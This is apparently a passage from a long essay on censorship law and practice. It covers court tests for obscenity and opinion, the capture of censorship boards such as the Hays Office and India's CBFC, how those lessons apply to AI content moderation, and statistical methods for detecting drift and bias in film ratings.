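Canada's Supreme Court replaced a moral test with a harm test by reinterpreting existing law. Donald Butler ran a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented hard-core pornography, and prosecutors charged him under a law against the "undue exploitation of sex". In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the court held that the state could restrict obscene material to prevent harm, but no longer just to enforce a moral standard.

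Judges had to ask what the community would tolerate other people seeing, given the harm that might result. Depictions of explicit sex with violence would almost always be illegal. Depictions of degrading or dehumanising sex would be illegal if the risk of harm was substantial. Other depictions of explicit sex would generally be legal, unless their makers had used children.

The court upheld the law on fairly weak evidence. It accepted that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to prove, and relied on the reasonable assumption that images change attitudes and beliefs. The Williams Committee had wanted far stronger proof. The court's assumption brings the Canadian test close to a value test, because the supposed harm begins when viewers adopt a bad attitude. It remains a harm test only because that attitude is supposed to lead to mistreatment of other people, particularly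 women.

In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), the court went further and stopped using community tolerance to decide what was indecent. It acquitted the owner of a Montreal club whose members met for group sex. Under the new test, prosecutors had to show harm or a significant risk of it, such as injury to participants or an imposition on unwilling onlookers. The harm had to be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society, and it had to threaten a value recognised in the constitution or a similar fundamental law, such as liberty or equality. Values therefore still mattered, but judges had to find them in the country's basic laws instead of guessing what the public believed.

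Officials can apply a harm test selectively. Canadian customs officers had to stop obscene imports, and after 1992 they had to use the harm test from *Butler* to identify them. For years they held up shipments to Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, while other bookshops imported some of the same titles without trouble. In 2000 the Supreme Court found that customs had discriminated against the shop.

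In *Little Sisters*, the Supreme Court of Canada blamed the officials, not the test, and left most of the legislation in place. For obscenity cases, it struck down a rule that made importers prove their goods were not obscene. The US Supreme Court had objected to the same burden of proof in a Maryland case. *Little Sisters* is better evidence of routine practice than most judgments because the courts considered years of shipments. One missing book could not have shown that officials were treating one kind of shop differently.

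### New Zealand's list of subjects

New Zealand's Court of Appeal directly considered whether a censor could ban opinions. Living Word Distributors had imported two American videos that opposed equal-rights claims by gay people and discussed the spread of AIDS. The industry's labelling body rated them suitable for ages 16 and over. After a complaint from the Human Rights Action Group, the state's Classification Office restricted them to adults, and in 1997 a review board banned them. The ban made it a crime to possess the videos, even for someone who didn't know they were illegal.

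The board decided that the videos represented gay people and people with HIV as inherently inferior. Soon after the appeal, Grant Huscroft wrote in the New Zealand Herald that the board clearly "hated these videos and the opinions they expressed".

The 1993 Act lets the censor ban a publication that deals with "matters such as sex, horror, crime, cruelty, or violence" in a way likely to injure the public good. The board thought that "such as" allowed it to consider any subject, as long as the publication was injurious. In *Living Word Distributors Limited v Human Rights Action Group (Wellington)* (2000), the Court of Appeal held instead that the censor may consider injury only if a publication deals with matters of the kinds listed. The judges added that the list "tends to point to activity rather than to the expression of opinion or attitude".

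The Act tells censors to give weight to whether a publication represents a group as inherently inferior on any ground listed in the country's anti-discrimination law. The court held that censors can weigh this only if the publication's subject is one the Act covers. Otherwise their remit would extend to employment status and political opinion, which are on the same list. The court also held that the board had made an error of law by assuming that freedom from discrimination overrides freedom of expression.

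The ruling made it much harder to ban an opinion, but some publications that expressed opinions still fell within the censor's power. The videos described some sexual practices, so they might have been among them. The court told the board to start again and assess whether the videos focused on political and social opinion.

Parliament amended the Act in February 2005, after a committee received 30 submissions and heard 18 witnesses, according to *Responding to the challenges*. Living Word's lawyer had urged Parliament not to add to the subjects the censor could consider, in Scoop's *Hate Speech Agenda And Censorship Concerns*. The New Zealand Daily News' *No hate speech provision in new law* (2005) reported that Phil Goff, the justice minister, said the amendment would not stop churches from releasing material that called homosexuality abnormal.

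The *Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993* supports Goff. The amendment confirmed that sexualised images of naked children count as dealing with sex. It also allowed age limits on publications with "highly offensive language" likely to cause serious harm to younger people, and on some others likely to injure the public good. It did not add opinions to the list of subjects. The Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry, set up after the 2019 mosque attacks, later proposed changing the Act as part of its work on hate speech. But in June 2026 the main definition still listed only the original five subjects.

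The new language rule is a harm test, and officials have struggled to apply it consistently. Wilson's *Offensive Language and Serious Harm* found that New Zealand's classification bodies had reached opposite conclusions about whether the same word was offensive and whether the same harm was serious.

### Where courts have upheld value tests

The European Court of Human Rights let Britain block a video on roughly the same grounds that the US Supreme Court had stopped New York from using in *Burstyn*. In 1989 the BBFC refused a certificate to *Visions of Ecstasy*, Nigel Wingrove's short video about the erotic visions of St Teresa of Avila. The board believed it broke English blasphemy law, which banned contemptuous or scurrilous treatment of Christianity. New York's definition of "sacrilegious" had been much the same, except that it covered every religion.

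In *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European court upheld the refusal by seven votes to two. It observed that English law let people attack Christian beliefs if they did so in an acceptable manner. It also gave governments more latitude to restrict speech about morals and religion than political speech, because European countries had no common view of what was needed to protect believers from insult.

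A rule that penalises contempt for only one religion protects some beliefs more than others. This is true even if the rule restricts only how people express a view, which makes it look less like a value test. Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in England and Wales in 2008, and the BBFC passed the video uncut for adults in 2012.

India's constitution expressly permits reasonable restrictions on speech in the interests of "decency or morality". Justice Douglas had remarked in *Kingsley* that a clause like this in the US Constitution would leave room to argue for moral censorship. India's Supreme Court accepted such an argument in *K. A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970). Abbas had made *A Tale of Four Cities*, a documentary contrasting wealth and poverty, and the censors objected to scenes of a red-light district. The government eventually agreed to certify the film without cuts, but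 the court ruled on the censorship system anyway.

In *Abbas*, the court upheld censorship before release, reasoning that films stir the emotions more deeply than other arts, and rejected the complaint that the rules were too vague. But it criticised the rules for failing to protect art, and warned against setting standards to suit the most depraved members of the audience. The decision therefore supports moral censorship that takes a film's merit into account.

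The same court gave political opinion much stronger protection in *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989). The Tamil film *Ore Oru Gramathile* criticised the policy of reserving jobs and college places by caste. The Madras High Court revoked its certificate, and the state warned of violence if cinemas showed it. The Supreme Court restored the certificate. It held that the danger must be close and directly connected to the film, like a spark in a powder keg, and that a government cannot suppress speech because opponents threaten to riot.

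The court did not overrule *Abbas*, and it still thought film censorship necessary. Under the two cases, the state may apply a value test to sexual morality, but must meet something near a strict harm test before it suppresses a political view because it fears unrest. This distinction works for many films, but sexual morality is often a political question too, as it was in the New Zealand videos.

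### Platforms and the state

Nearly all of this law restrains governments. In *Living Word*, New Zealand's Court of Appeal said that the country's Bill of Rights limits "governmental, not private conduct". The Bill of Rights applied to the review board because the board performed a public function. A classification board that used AI would presumably have the same duties, and a US court ruled in 2026 on humanities grants that officials had screened with ChatGPT. This law generally doesn't bind a social network that writes its own rules.

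In the United States, the Constitution may protect a platform's moderation choices. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion likened platforms to newspaper editors when they select posts for their main feeds under their own standards. It also held that Texas could not interfere just to achieve what the state considered a better balance of views. On this reasoning, a platform could refuse to recommend films that approve of adultery, although New York could not ban such a film.

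It is less clear whether this protection extends to a platform that leaves the judgment to AI. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when an owner simply tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model decides what is hateful. An operator who writes detailed definitions and examples into a policy prompt would have a good claim to have made such a choice, having decided much more than one who asks a model to remove "immoral" posts.

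A government may still be bound by the limits on its power when it works through a company. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court cited *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), about a state commission that reviewed publications thought to corrupt the young. The commission had no power to ban anything, but its pressure achieved the same result, and the Court held this "system of informal censorship" unconstitutional. A platform that adopts a value test by choice is therefore in a different legal position from one that adopts it under threat from officials, though users may find it hard to tell which has happened.

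Platforms have reasons to be cautious about value tests even where the law allows them. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) compare blocking speech in advance with responding to it afterwards. They imagine a button that painlessly prevents every assault. Because Canadian law defines assault as any intentional touching without consent, the button would also prevent comforting hugs. Automated filters similarly risk blocking harmless speech when the rule behind them is too broad.

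Chiao and Harel accept that the volume of online speech counts in favour of filters. They cite an estimate that more than 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute, far too much for *Freedman*'s system, in which a judge rules on each disputed film. But they also see some value in speech that breaks a norm, because deciding how to respond gives people a chance to reconsider whether they still believe in it. They conclude that blocking in advance works best for narrowly defined, high-stakes speech, under norms that are stable and widely shared. A ban on films that approve of adultery would do badly by that standard, because judges could not agree on which films it covered and attitudes to adultery vary.

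## Capture of boards in the archival record

Letters, office memos and parliamentary debates are better evidence than court judgments of who influenced a board before it reached a decision. Some boards left a great many of these records, which include evidence of capture, meaning control of a board's decisions by an interest it should judge impartially.

An outside interest can capture a board in four main ways: by choosing its members, paying its costs, organising complaints to it, or supplying so much of the work it judges that the board cannot realistically refuse. Pressure alone is not capture, because a board may resist. The most convincing cases have records of both the pressure and a decision that changed because of it.

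### Hollywood's own censors

In 1922 the major American studios set up a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), under the Republican politician Will Hays. Flinders University Library, which hosts a digital archive of the association's papers, describes it as the way the companies cooperated wherever they were not competing. The association adopted the Production Code in 1930 and employed the staff who applied it, so the studios paid for the office that judged their films.

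The studios controlled appeals too. If a studio disagreed with the staff, a jury of the studios' heads of production decided whether the film met the Code. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* describes how this worked in late 1932. The jury accepted that the quality of Hemingway's novel excused the film of *A Farewell to Arms* for technically breaking the Code. Paramount also announced a film of Mae West's play *Diamond Lil*, which the association had prohibited. Hays ordered his staff not to give an opinion on the script, but the association's directors let the film go ahead on condition that it followed the Code and its publicity did not mention the play. The system depended on the people who submitted work to it, and a producer who voted against another studio's film knew that the other studio might soon be judging one of theirs.

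Catholics had influenced the Code from the start. Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher in Chicago, recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to draft it, and both the Catholics and the association agreed to keep the Church's involvement secret. Lord's ideas are most visible in the general principles, including the one about the audience's sympathy.

Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist, came to Hollywood in 1932 to manage the association's publicity, and by August 1933 he was in effect running the staff who applied the Code. He wanted to abolish the jury, and wrote constantly to Quigley and other prominent Catholics about how to make the studios give way. According to Reason (2007), he helped write the archbishop's speech that launched the Legion of Decency. Catholics who joined pledged to avoid films that offended "decency and Christian morality".

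Breen had planned much of the campaign, though it looked like a spontaneous protest. In March 1934 he proposed that the bishops threaten boycotts in cities where a major company owned many cinemas. The only large boycott took place in Philadelphia, where many of the cinemas belonged to Warner Bros., the last studio holding out against him. The boycott reportedly reduced takings by 40 per cent. In June the association abolished the jury and renamed its Hollywood office the Production Code Administration (PCA), with Breen in charge. Members agreed not to release a film without the PCA's certificate. At the bishops' request, the association also added a fine of $25,000 for violations, but it never tried to collect one. Maltby thinks collecting it would probably have broken antitrust law.

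Maltby argues that Hays was using Breen and Quigley at least as much as they were using him. Hays wanted the studios to obey the Code so that the federal government would not regulate the industry, and the boycott made them obey without his having to confront them himself. This seems more plausible than a simple Catholic takeover of the Code, which these events could suggest, because the studios kept the final say. A US government monograph, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), notes that Breen's findings could be appealed only to the presidents of the member companies.

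*Production Code Administration (Hays Office)* cites an estimate by Hays that 98 per cent of films distributed in the United States carried the PCA's seal by the end of the 1930s. Breen used this position to protect powerful groups as well as morals. He rejected material that made a US senator the villain, or that reflected badly on lawyers, doctors or bankers as a class. He warned Columbia that its newspaper comedy *His Girl Friday* might offend journalists, and the film-makers promised to cut the drunken reporters. To make the drama *Winterset* sound less radical, he suggested replacing "capitalist" with "lunatic". His letters increasingly mixed rulings under the Code with predictions about foreign censors and with the association's policy of not upsetting anyone important, so producers could not always tell which demands were compulsory.

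Producers treated many of these demands as negotiable. Writers left in material they expected to lose, hoping to trade it for something else. Hal Wallis, head of production at Warner Bros., complained of "silly letters" from Breen's office and advised a colleague to invite the staff to a meeting and talk them out of their demands.

Breen's Catholic allies did not always get their way. In 1938 the PCA approved *Blockade*, a film about the Spanish Civil War, while Breen was on holiday. The Knights of Columbus, a Catholic organisation, attacked it as communist propaganda, and Breen defended it without much conviction. Quigley then proposed that the Code ban films that created sympathy for political theories "alien to, and subversive of, American institutions". The association instead narrowed the PCA's jurisdiction in 1939, mostly to protect itself. The Justice Department had sued the major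 studios, alleging that they used the Code to censor the whole industry and to hold back competitors who might have made more controversial films.

### The German consul in Los Angeles

A 1932 German law could shut a studio out of the German market for distributing an anti-German film anywhere in the world. The historian Ben Urwand argues in *The Collaboration* (2013) that the studios therefore let Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles, dictate cuts. Thomas Doherty, whose *Hollywood and Hitler* came out the same year, thinks Gyssling was a meddling outsider and Breen had the real power to censor.

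Harvard Magazine's *Collaboration between Hitler and Hollywood Documented by Harvard's Urwand* (2013) describes how Urwand found his evidence. The consul's surviving files fitted in a shoebox, but the files of other German embassies and consulates showed that he had reported the studios' agreed cuts to Berlin. Berlin then told diplomats around the world to check for the cuts at their local cinemas. The correspondence often used the word *Zusammenarbeit*, which Urwand translates as "collaboration", the word he used in his book's title. Doherty called that title "a slander".

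The two historians disagree most clearly about *The Mad Dog of Europe*, an anti-Nazi film that a producer proposed in 1933 and no studio would make. According to Pogorelskin's *Book Review*, Urwand believes that Gyssling "probably" threatened to have all American films banned from Germany, but admits that this is uncertain. Doherty emphasises Breen's ruling that the film was propaganda and might lead people to accuse the industry's many Jewish executives of using the screen for their own purposes.

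Both historians accept that the studios wanted to protect their German business. The would-be producer, Al Rosen, testified that Louis B. Mayer of MGM had told him that "we have terrific income in Germany". Rosen was suing MGM's parent company at the time, but the judge who dismissed his case did not dispute this part of his story. But money may not have been the only reason. Jerome Christensen, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation, also opposed the film because it feared an antisemitic reaction.

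Urwand's discoveries are valuable, but they do not show that Gyssling was in control. Urwand's introduction mentions detailed reports on the consul, but Pogorelskin could not find them in his footnotes. She also argues that Gyssling had no authority to expel Warner Bros. from Germany, a decision that came from Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Christensen notes that four of the major studios had left Germany by mid-1934, so much of what Urwand attributes to Hollywood applies only to MGM, Fox and Paramount.

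Doherty's reading is more convincing, but it still reflects badly on the PCA. The Code required films to represent other nations fairly. *Hollywood and the Nazis*, in the Jewish Review of Books, quotes Doherty as writing that Breen and Hays turned this requirement into a policy of ignoring the faults of any regime, especially one with "a lucrative market". On either account, a foreign market affected what Americans could see.

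### Comics publishers and their rival

The Comics Code Authority, founded in 1954, also belonged to a trade association. According to Monkeys Fighting Robots' *Context Is Key*, the publisher of Archie Comics chaired the association, and a special committee included people from the companies that became DC and Marvel. They competed with William Gaines's EC Comics, which specialised in the horror stories that the new code largely banned.

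EC planned to reprint "Judgment Day" in an issue dated January–February 1956, after the Authority objected to another story. In "Judgment Day", an astronaut visits a planet of robots to decide whether it can join a galactic union, and rejects it because the robots segregate by colour. The last panel reveals that the astronaut is Black. The writer, Al Feldstein, recalled in a quote published by Popverse that the Authority's administrator, Judge Charles Murphy, told him, "It can't be a Black man". Feldstein protested that this was the whole point of the story, and Gaines threatened to go to the press.

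Accounts of the outcome differ. According to the Library of Congress, the Authority rejected the story and Gaines printed it anyway. According to Codedread, a personal blog, Murphy gave in but asked EC to remove the beads of sweat from the astronaut's face, and EC left them in.

If Feldstein remembered the dispute correctly, it is good evidence of Murphy's prejudice but weak evidence of capture, because nothing in his account suggests that rival publishers told Murphy what to do. They had more influence when they wrote the code, since its rules on horror hurt EC more than they hurt *Archie*.

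### Complaints to the Irish board

The members of Ireland's publications board could not read every book on sale, so they relied on other people to send them objectionable ones. The Catholic groups that had campaigned for the 1929 Act were well placed to do this. Complainants could therefore influence which books the board considered, even if they could not influence its verdicts.

In late 1942 the Irish Senate spent several days debating a motion by Sir John Keane that the censorship board had lost public confidence. Keane attacked its ban on *The Tailor and Ansty*, Eric Cross's record of the conversation of an elderly tailor and his wife in County Cork. The parliamentary record, *Censorship of Publications* (Oireachtas, 1942), shows one opponent complaining that such motions wasted the Senate's time. Even the senator who seconded the motion had "the greatest sympathy" with the censors,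 and had stepped in because Keane was not sure of finding anyone else. The Senate rejected the motion.

Keane had read passages from the book aloud, but the official report replaced them with "The Senator quoted from the book". According to the Oireachtas record for 2 December 1942, another senator complained that the same formula had replaced a harmless quotation from the book's jacket. Readers of the report therefore could not judge whether the passages were indecent.

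The debate shows that the board's critics had little support in the Senate. It does not show that religious groups controlled the board, though they may not have needed to. The seconder called the censors' work "a beastly, unpaid, voluntary job", and such work is likely to attract people who already believe in it. If the members agreed with the complainants from the beginning, there would have been no pressure to record in the archive.

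Parliament created an appeal board in 1946, and in 1967 it limited bans for indecency to twelve years, so a complaint could no longer get a book banned indefinitely. The censorship board had sometimes banned essentially the same book twice. For these cases, an amendment debated in Oireachtas' *Censorship of Publications Bill, 1967* (1967) counted the time limit from the earlier ban.

The Acts led to bans on over 12,000 publications, according to Irish Legal News' *Censorship laws fallen into desuetude to be abolished*. The Acts fell out of use long before anyone moved to repeal them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Censorship law dating from 1929 to be repealed* (2023) reports that the appeal board has been defunct since 2012 and that the last members of the main board finished their terms in November 2021. In November 2023 the government approved plans to repeal the Acts and dissolve both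 boards.

### Government appointments in India

India's government appoints the Central Board of Film Certification (CBFC) and the advisory panels that watch the films. The board's chair, Leela Samson, resigned in January 2015. *Leela Samson Resigns from the CBFC* quotes a statement attributing the resignation to "interference, coercion and corruption" involving panel members and officers appointed by the ministry. Samson also complained that the board had not met for over nine months because the ministry had "no funds". If she was right, the government was weakening the board through its budget as well as its appointments.

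The resignation followed a dispute over *MSG: The Messenger of God*, a film featuring the leader of a religious sect. The board refused to certify it, but an appeal tribunal, which the government has since abolished, cleared it within a week, much faster than usual. Samson denied resigning over the film. The Hindu reported that the tribunal's decision had apparently triggered the resignations, and Scroll.in reported that ten of the 23 members had left.

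The minister responsible, Arun Jaitley, dismissed those who left as "UPA appointees", meaning the previous governing coalition had chosen them. He said they had themselves to blame for any corruption, according to Eastern Mirror. Samson had partly anticipated this reply. Firstpost reported that she told a television channel that the problems began under the UPA and that "panel workers are chosen as they are party workers". If both were right, a change of government could not solve the problem, because each new government would inherit the power to appoint.

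The board did not always give in. It released *PK*, a comedy that mocks religious leaders, without any cuts, and Scroll.in reported that Samson had accused the government of interfering over that decision. A fellow member said Samson had also worked hard to train film examiners, which may have made them harder to pressure.

In 2016 a committee led by the director Shyam Benegal proposed that the board stop ordering cuts and only assign age categories, according to a summary from the Parliament of India. The committee's *Report of Expert committee* describes concern across the industry about who sat on the advisory panels and how they were chosen. LiveLaw's *Shyam Benegal Committee submits its report on Cinematograph Act/ Rules* adds that the board would shrink to nine members and a chair, who would stay out of decisions on individual films. All the committee's members worked in film and so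 had an interest in weaker censorship, but they identified the same problem as Samson.

The committee also wanted other bodies, including the National Film Development Corporation, to recommend panel members, according to the website of Bhawana Somaaya, who sat on the committee. The government might have kept some indirect influence because it owns that corporation. By December 2024 the government had adopted several of the committee's other proposals, including new age categories and more women on the board and panels, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. But the board was still demanding changes to films in 2026.

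One of those films was *Jana Nayagan*, starring Vijay, an actor who had founded a political party called TVK. It was due in cinemas on 9 January 2026, but the board did not clear it until July, according to Scroll.in's *Tamil Nadu CM Vijay's 'Jana Nayagan' film cleared with 'A' certificate* (2026). By then Vijay had become chief minister of the state of Tamil Nadu. The film received an adults-only certificate after 12 changes and a court battle over concerns about religious sentiments, according to *'Jana Nayagan' Clears CBFC Hurdle, Gets 'A' Rating* (2026). The Tamil newspaper Maalai Malar reported that references to TVK and a scene with the national flag were among the material changed.

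Either a national government trying to hinder a rival or nervous examiners might have caused the film's delay. The director, H. Vinoth, said there were other reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *What really happened between the CBFC and Jana Nayagan team?* (2026). The board has also faced pressure to be stricter. In August the Madras High Court closed a case seeking reconsideration of the certificate over allegedly objectionable content, according to Sajeev's *Madras High Court Closes Plea Seeking Reconsideration Of "Jana Nayagan" Movie Certification* (2026). Settling which pressures mattered would require the board's internal correspondence.

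### What the archives leave out

Such correspondence often survives by luck. In 1965 Hollywood's trade association copied some of the MPPDA's papers onto microfilm and disposed of the originals. Maltby copied twelve reels in 1984. The association later donated its records to a film library, but by then it had mislaid several reels. Maltby's copies are now the only ones left of most of the collection, and Flinders University Library has about 35,000 pages online.

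Historians are also drawn to scandals. Maltby complains that many accounts of Hollywood in the early 1930s rely on around 25 films, roughly 1 per cent of its output. They also tend to repeat the industry's publicity, which exaggerated how badly the Code had worked before 1934 to make the reforms look more dramatic. In India, the CBFC's annual report lists more than 1,800 Indian feature films for the year to March 2015, nearly half of them with cuts. Very few made the news. Archives can therefore show how capture happened in particular cases, but they are a poor guide to how common it was.

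### Routes into AI moderation

Whoever writes the policy prompt for an AI moderator has much of the power that a ministry has when it appoints a board, but people on a board can object. Samson's board passed *PK* uncut, and its members later resigned publicly in protest. A platform's owner can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon without replacing anyone. Unless the operator keeps and publishes the old versions, users may not find out the rule has changed.

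The company that supplies the model has a less visible influence, through training choices that affect how the model interprets vague words such as "discredit", whatever the prompt says. The supplier might also have a stake in the result, for example if a platform used the model to judge posts about the supplier or its competitors. The comics publishers had a similar conflict of interest, but their influence was easier to challenge because Feldstein knew whom to argue with.

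Some operators also use examples labelled by people, either to train a model or to check its verdicts. Choosing the labellers is much like choosing India's advisory panels. If the labellers all belong to the same party or church, they will probably agree, and operators could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Organised complaints have the closest counterpart in AI moderation, because most platforms let users report posts. If reports determine what the model examines, a campaign can pick its targets, much as complainants could in Ireland. The Legion of Decency needed bishops and a national pledge drive, but a small group with the right software can file thousands of reports. An operator could stop campaigns from choosing what the model examines by having it examine every post, which is now cheap enough to be realistic. But that would not help if the operator also treated many reports as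 evidence that a post broke the rules.

Platforms also depend on the people they moderate, since popular accounts and advertisers bring in money. An operator can keep the model from favouring them by withholding the account name, although some posts are hard to interpret without it. The operator can still overrule the model afterwards, as the MPPDA's directors did for Paramount and Mae West.

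## Drift and bias in rating decisions

Most of a board's decisions never cause a scandal or a court case, but with enough ratings or cuts to compare, researchers can look for drift, a change over time in how the board judges the same content under the same written rule. Drift is hard to identify because films change too. A board that gives fewer adult ratings than it did ten years ago may have become more lenient, or film-makers may have toned down their work.

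### Telling a new standard from new films

A researcher can separate these explanations by comparing films from different years that have similar content. A simple model for this is:

P(rating at least k) = σ(θ_k + βx + γt)

The left side is the probability that a film receives rating k or a stricter one. On the right, x measures the film's content, such as the number of violent scenes, and t is the year. β is the weight the board gives to content, and θ_k is a constant for each rating, lower for the stricter ratings because fewer films receive them. The logistic function, σ, turns the total into a probability.

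The parameter γ measures drift. If it is zero, films with the same content have the same chance of a strict rating in any year. The board is becoming more lenient if γ is negative and stricter if it is positive. If γ is −0.1 a year and a film had a 50 per cent chance of an adult rating in 1992, a film with the same content would have a 27 per cent chance in 2002.

The drift estimate γ can be misleading if the content measure x leaves out something the board cares about. If studios remove the blood from shootings and x counts only shootings, the board may give milder ratings because the films are less gory. γ would then be negative even though the board's standard had not changed. The people who measure x can drift too, and if they grow more tolerant at the same pace as the board, γ will stay near zero even though the standard has changed. A board may also become more lenient about violence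 while getting stricter about sex, so each kind of content needs its own drift term.

Researchers can test for drift by having today's examiners re-rate old titles without knowing the year or the original rating, then comparing the new ratings with the old ones. The examiners should also re-rate some recent titles to measure how much they disagree when the standard is stable, as they often do. It is hard to hide a film's age, because clothes and cars reveal it and examiners will recognize famous titles. Using obscure films would help, as would using scripts with the dates removed.

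### Ratings creep in American films

The Hollywood studios' trade association, by then called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), replaced the Production Code with age ratings in 1968. The ratings now run from G, for everyone, through PG, PG-13 and R to NC-17, for adults only. Anyone can buy a ticket to a PG-13 film, although the rating means that some material may not suit children under 13. Children under 17 need an adult with them to see an R-rated film.

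Many parents suspected that MPAA film ratings were becoming more lenient, a trend known as ratings creep. Thompson and Yokota tested this in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), using content scores for American releases from 1992 to 2003. The scores came from two websites for parents, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, and agreed well with each other. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004), violence had increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. Thompson and Yokota concluded that the MPAA had become less strict.

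The data fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the average within a rating can rise without a change in the standard. If PG-13 covers violence scores from 4 to 6, and studios start aiming for 6, the PG-13 average will go up even though the board still draws the line in the same place. The model avoids this problem by predicting each film's rating from its content.

The scores covered only violence, sex and swearing, so they also missed some things that matter to parents. National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* discusses a PG-rated film and its G-rated sequel, which the press had used to illustrate the study. The original contained some mildly risqué jokes that the sequel lacked. It also dealt with marital estrangement and divorce, which the reviewer thought many children might find more stressful than anything in the sequel.

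Jack Valenti, who had devised the rating system, raised a different objection, which defended drift more than it denied it. He told The Harvard Crimson that the study, which the newspaper said covered 1,906 films, was "deeply flawed" because it assumed that every decade was the same.

Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, found better evidence that the standard for violence had changed. They coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Violent films that would once have received an R increasingly received a PG-13, but there was no such pattern for sex. Thompson and Yokota had found more sex in three of the ratings, but they used a broader range of films and a different measure.

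### Guns in PG-13 films

In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013) measured content more carefully than most studies do. They sampled 945 films from the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012 and found that the rate of violence had more than doubled. For the 420 films released since 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, they also counted the five-minute segments in which someone shot a living target. The coders did not know a film's year or rating, and they agreed closely with one another.

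| Rating | Trend in gun violence, 1985–2012 |
|---|---|
| G and PG | Slight fall, averaging 1.26 segments an hour |
| PG-13 | Rise from zero in 1985–86 to above the R average in 2012 |
| R | No trend, averaging 2.15 segments an hour |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2013), where several of the researchers worked, announced that gun violence in PG-13 films had "more than tripled". A later article from the same group, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, described the same finding as "more than doubled". Neither multiple means much because the series starts at zero, so the size of the increase depends on which baseline the researchers choose. The comparison with R-rated films is more informative.

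The content of PG-13 films clearly changed, but the count of shootings alone is weak evidence that the board broke with its own standard. The MPAA's description of PG-13 allows violence that is "generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent", so a film can have many shootings and qualify if they look unrealistic. PG-13 films usually leave out the blood and suffering, which Bushman and colleagues did not measure. Studios also had a growing reason to make violent films that fitted the rating. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films*, PG-13 films rose from less than a third of the top 30 films in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, while R-rated films fell from 40 to 23 per cent.

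### How raters might become more lenient

Raters watch many films and may get used to what they see. Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014), in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, showed 1,000 American parents six short scenes of violence or sex. After each scene, the parents gave the youngest age at which they thought someone should see the film. For violence, the average fell from 16.9 years after the first scene to 13.9 after the last, and for sex it fell from 17.2 to 14.0. The scenes were shown in random order, so the drop can't be due to later scenes being milder.

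The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014) reports that parents who had watched violence also became more accepting of sex, and that those who had watched sex became more accepting of violence. Romer suggested that a second viewing alone might lead a professional rater to lower a film's rating from R to PG-13.

That is a big inference to draw from an online study that took about 20 minutes. Parents had nothing to compare the first scene with, so some may have answered cautiously at first and then adjusted once they knew what to expect. Trained raters have already seen hundreds of films and might not shift in the same way. The study also did not test whether the parents were still more lenient a week later.

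Four years later, the same group found that numbness was probably the wrong explanation, at least for gun violence. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 610 parents to watch four clips in which a character's use of a gun seemed either justified or unjustified. The researchers had edited out any graphic consequences. Parents in both groups became more upset as they watched. But those who watched justified violence increasingly saw it as justified and became more willing to let their own child see the film.

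This suggests that people who rate violence are partly judging whether the person with the gun is justified. A rating meant to protect children from disturbing scenes, which is a harm test, can therefore include an unwritten value test. Two boards could count the same number of shootings but give different ratings because they disagree about whether the hero was right to shoot.

### Milder ratings for the big studios

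A board can also treat similar films differently in the same year. Waguespack and Sorenson (2011), in *The Ratings Game*, compared films with similar Kids-in-Mind scores and found that the MPAA gave milder ratings to those distributed by its own member studios. Films by well-connected producers and directors also got milder ratings. In the model, this bias would be an extra term, δs, where s is 1 for a member studio's film and 0 otherwise. A negative δ would mean that member studios get milder ratings for the same measured content.

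Sorenson estimated that an independent film with a moderate amount of sex and violence might be twice as likely to get an R as a similar film from a major studio, according to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010). This matters financially because films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76 per cent more at the box office than films rated R.

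The studios pay for the association that rates their films, much as they paid for the office that applied the Production Code, so an obvious suspicion is that they influence the ratings. However, Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG* describes the raters as a team of eight parents who, according to the MPAA, had no previous connection with the industry. Sorenson thought they might feel pressure to be kind to famous film-makers, or might be star-struck. Waguespack and Sorenson also suggested that raters typecast directors, since those with a history of R-rated films got stricter ratings than others for similar content.

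The gap may also have less troubling explanations. Large studios have more practice at fitting in as much explicit material as they can without getting an R, and a content score may miss the small differences in framing or editing involved. Some independent film-makers may not mind an R, or may want one to show adults that a film is meant for them. Having raters watch films without credits and logos would help to settle the matter. If the gap disappeared, the names were probably responsible, whereas a remaining gap would probably mean that the films differed in some way the scores had missed. Raters would still recognise well-known actors, so the test would be better at detecting favouritism towards studios than towards stars.

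### Cuts ordered in India

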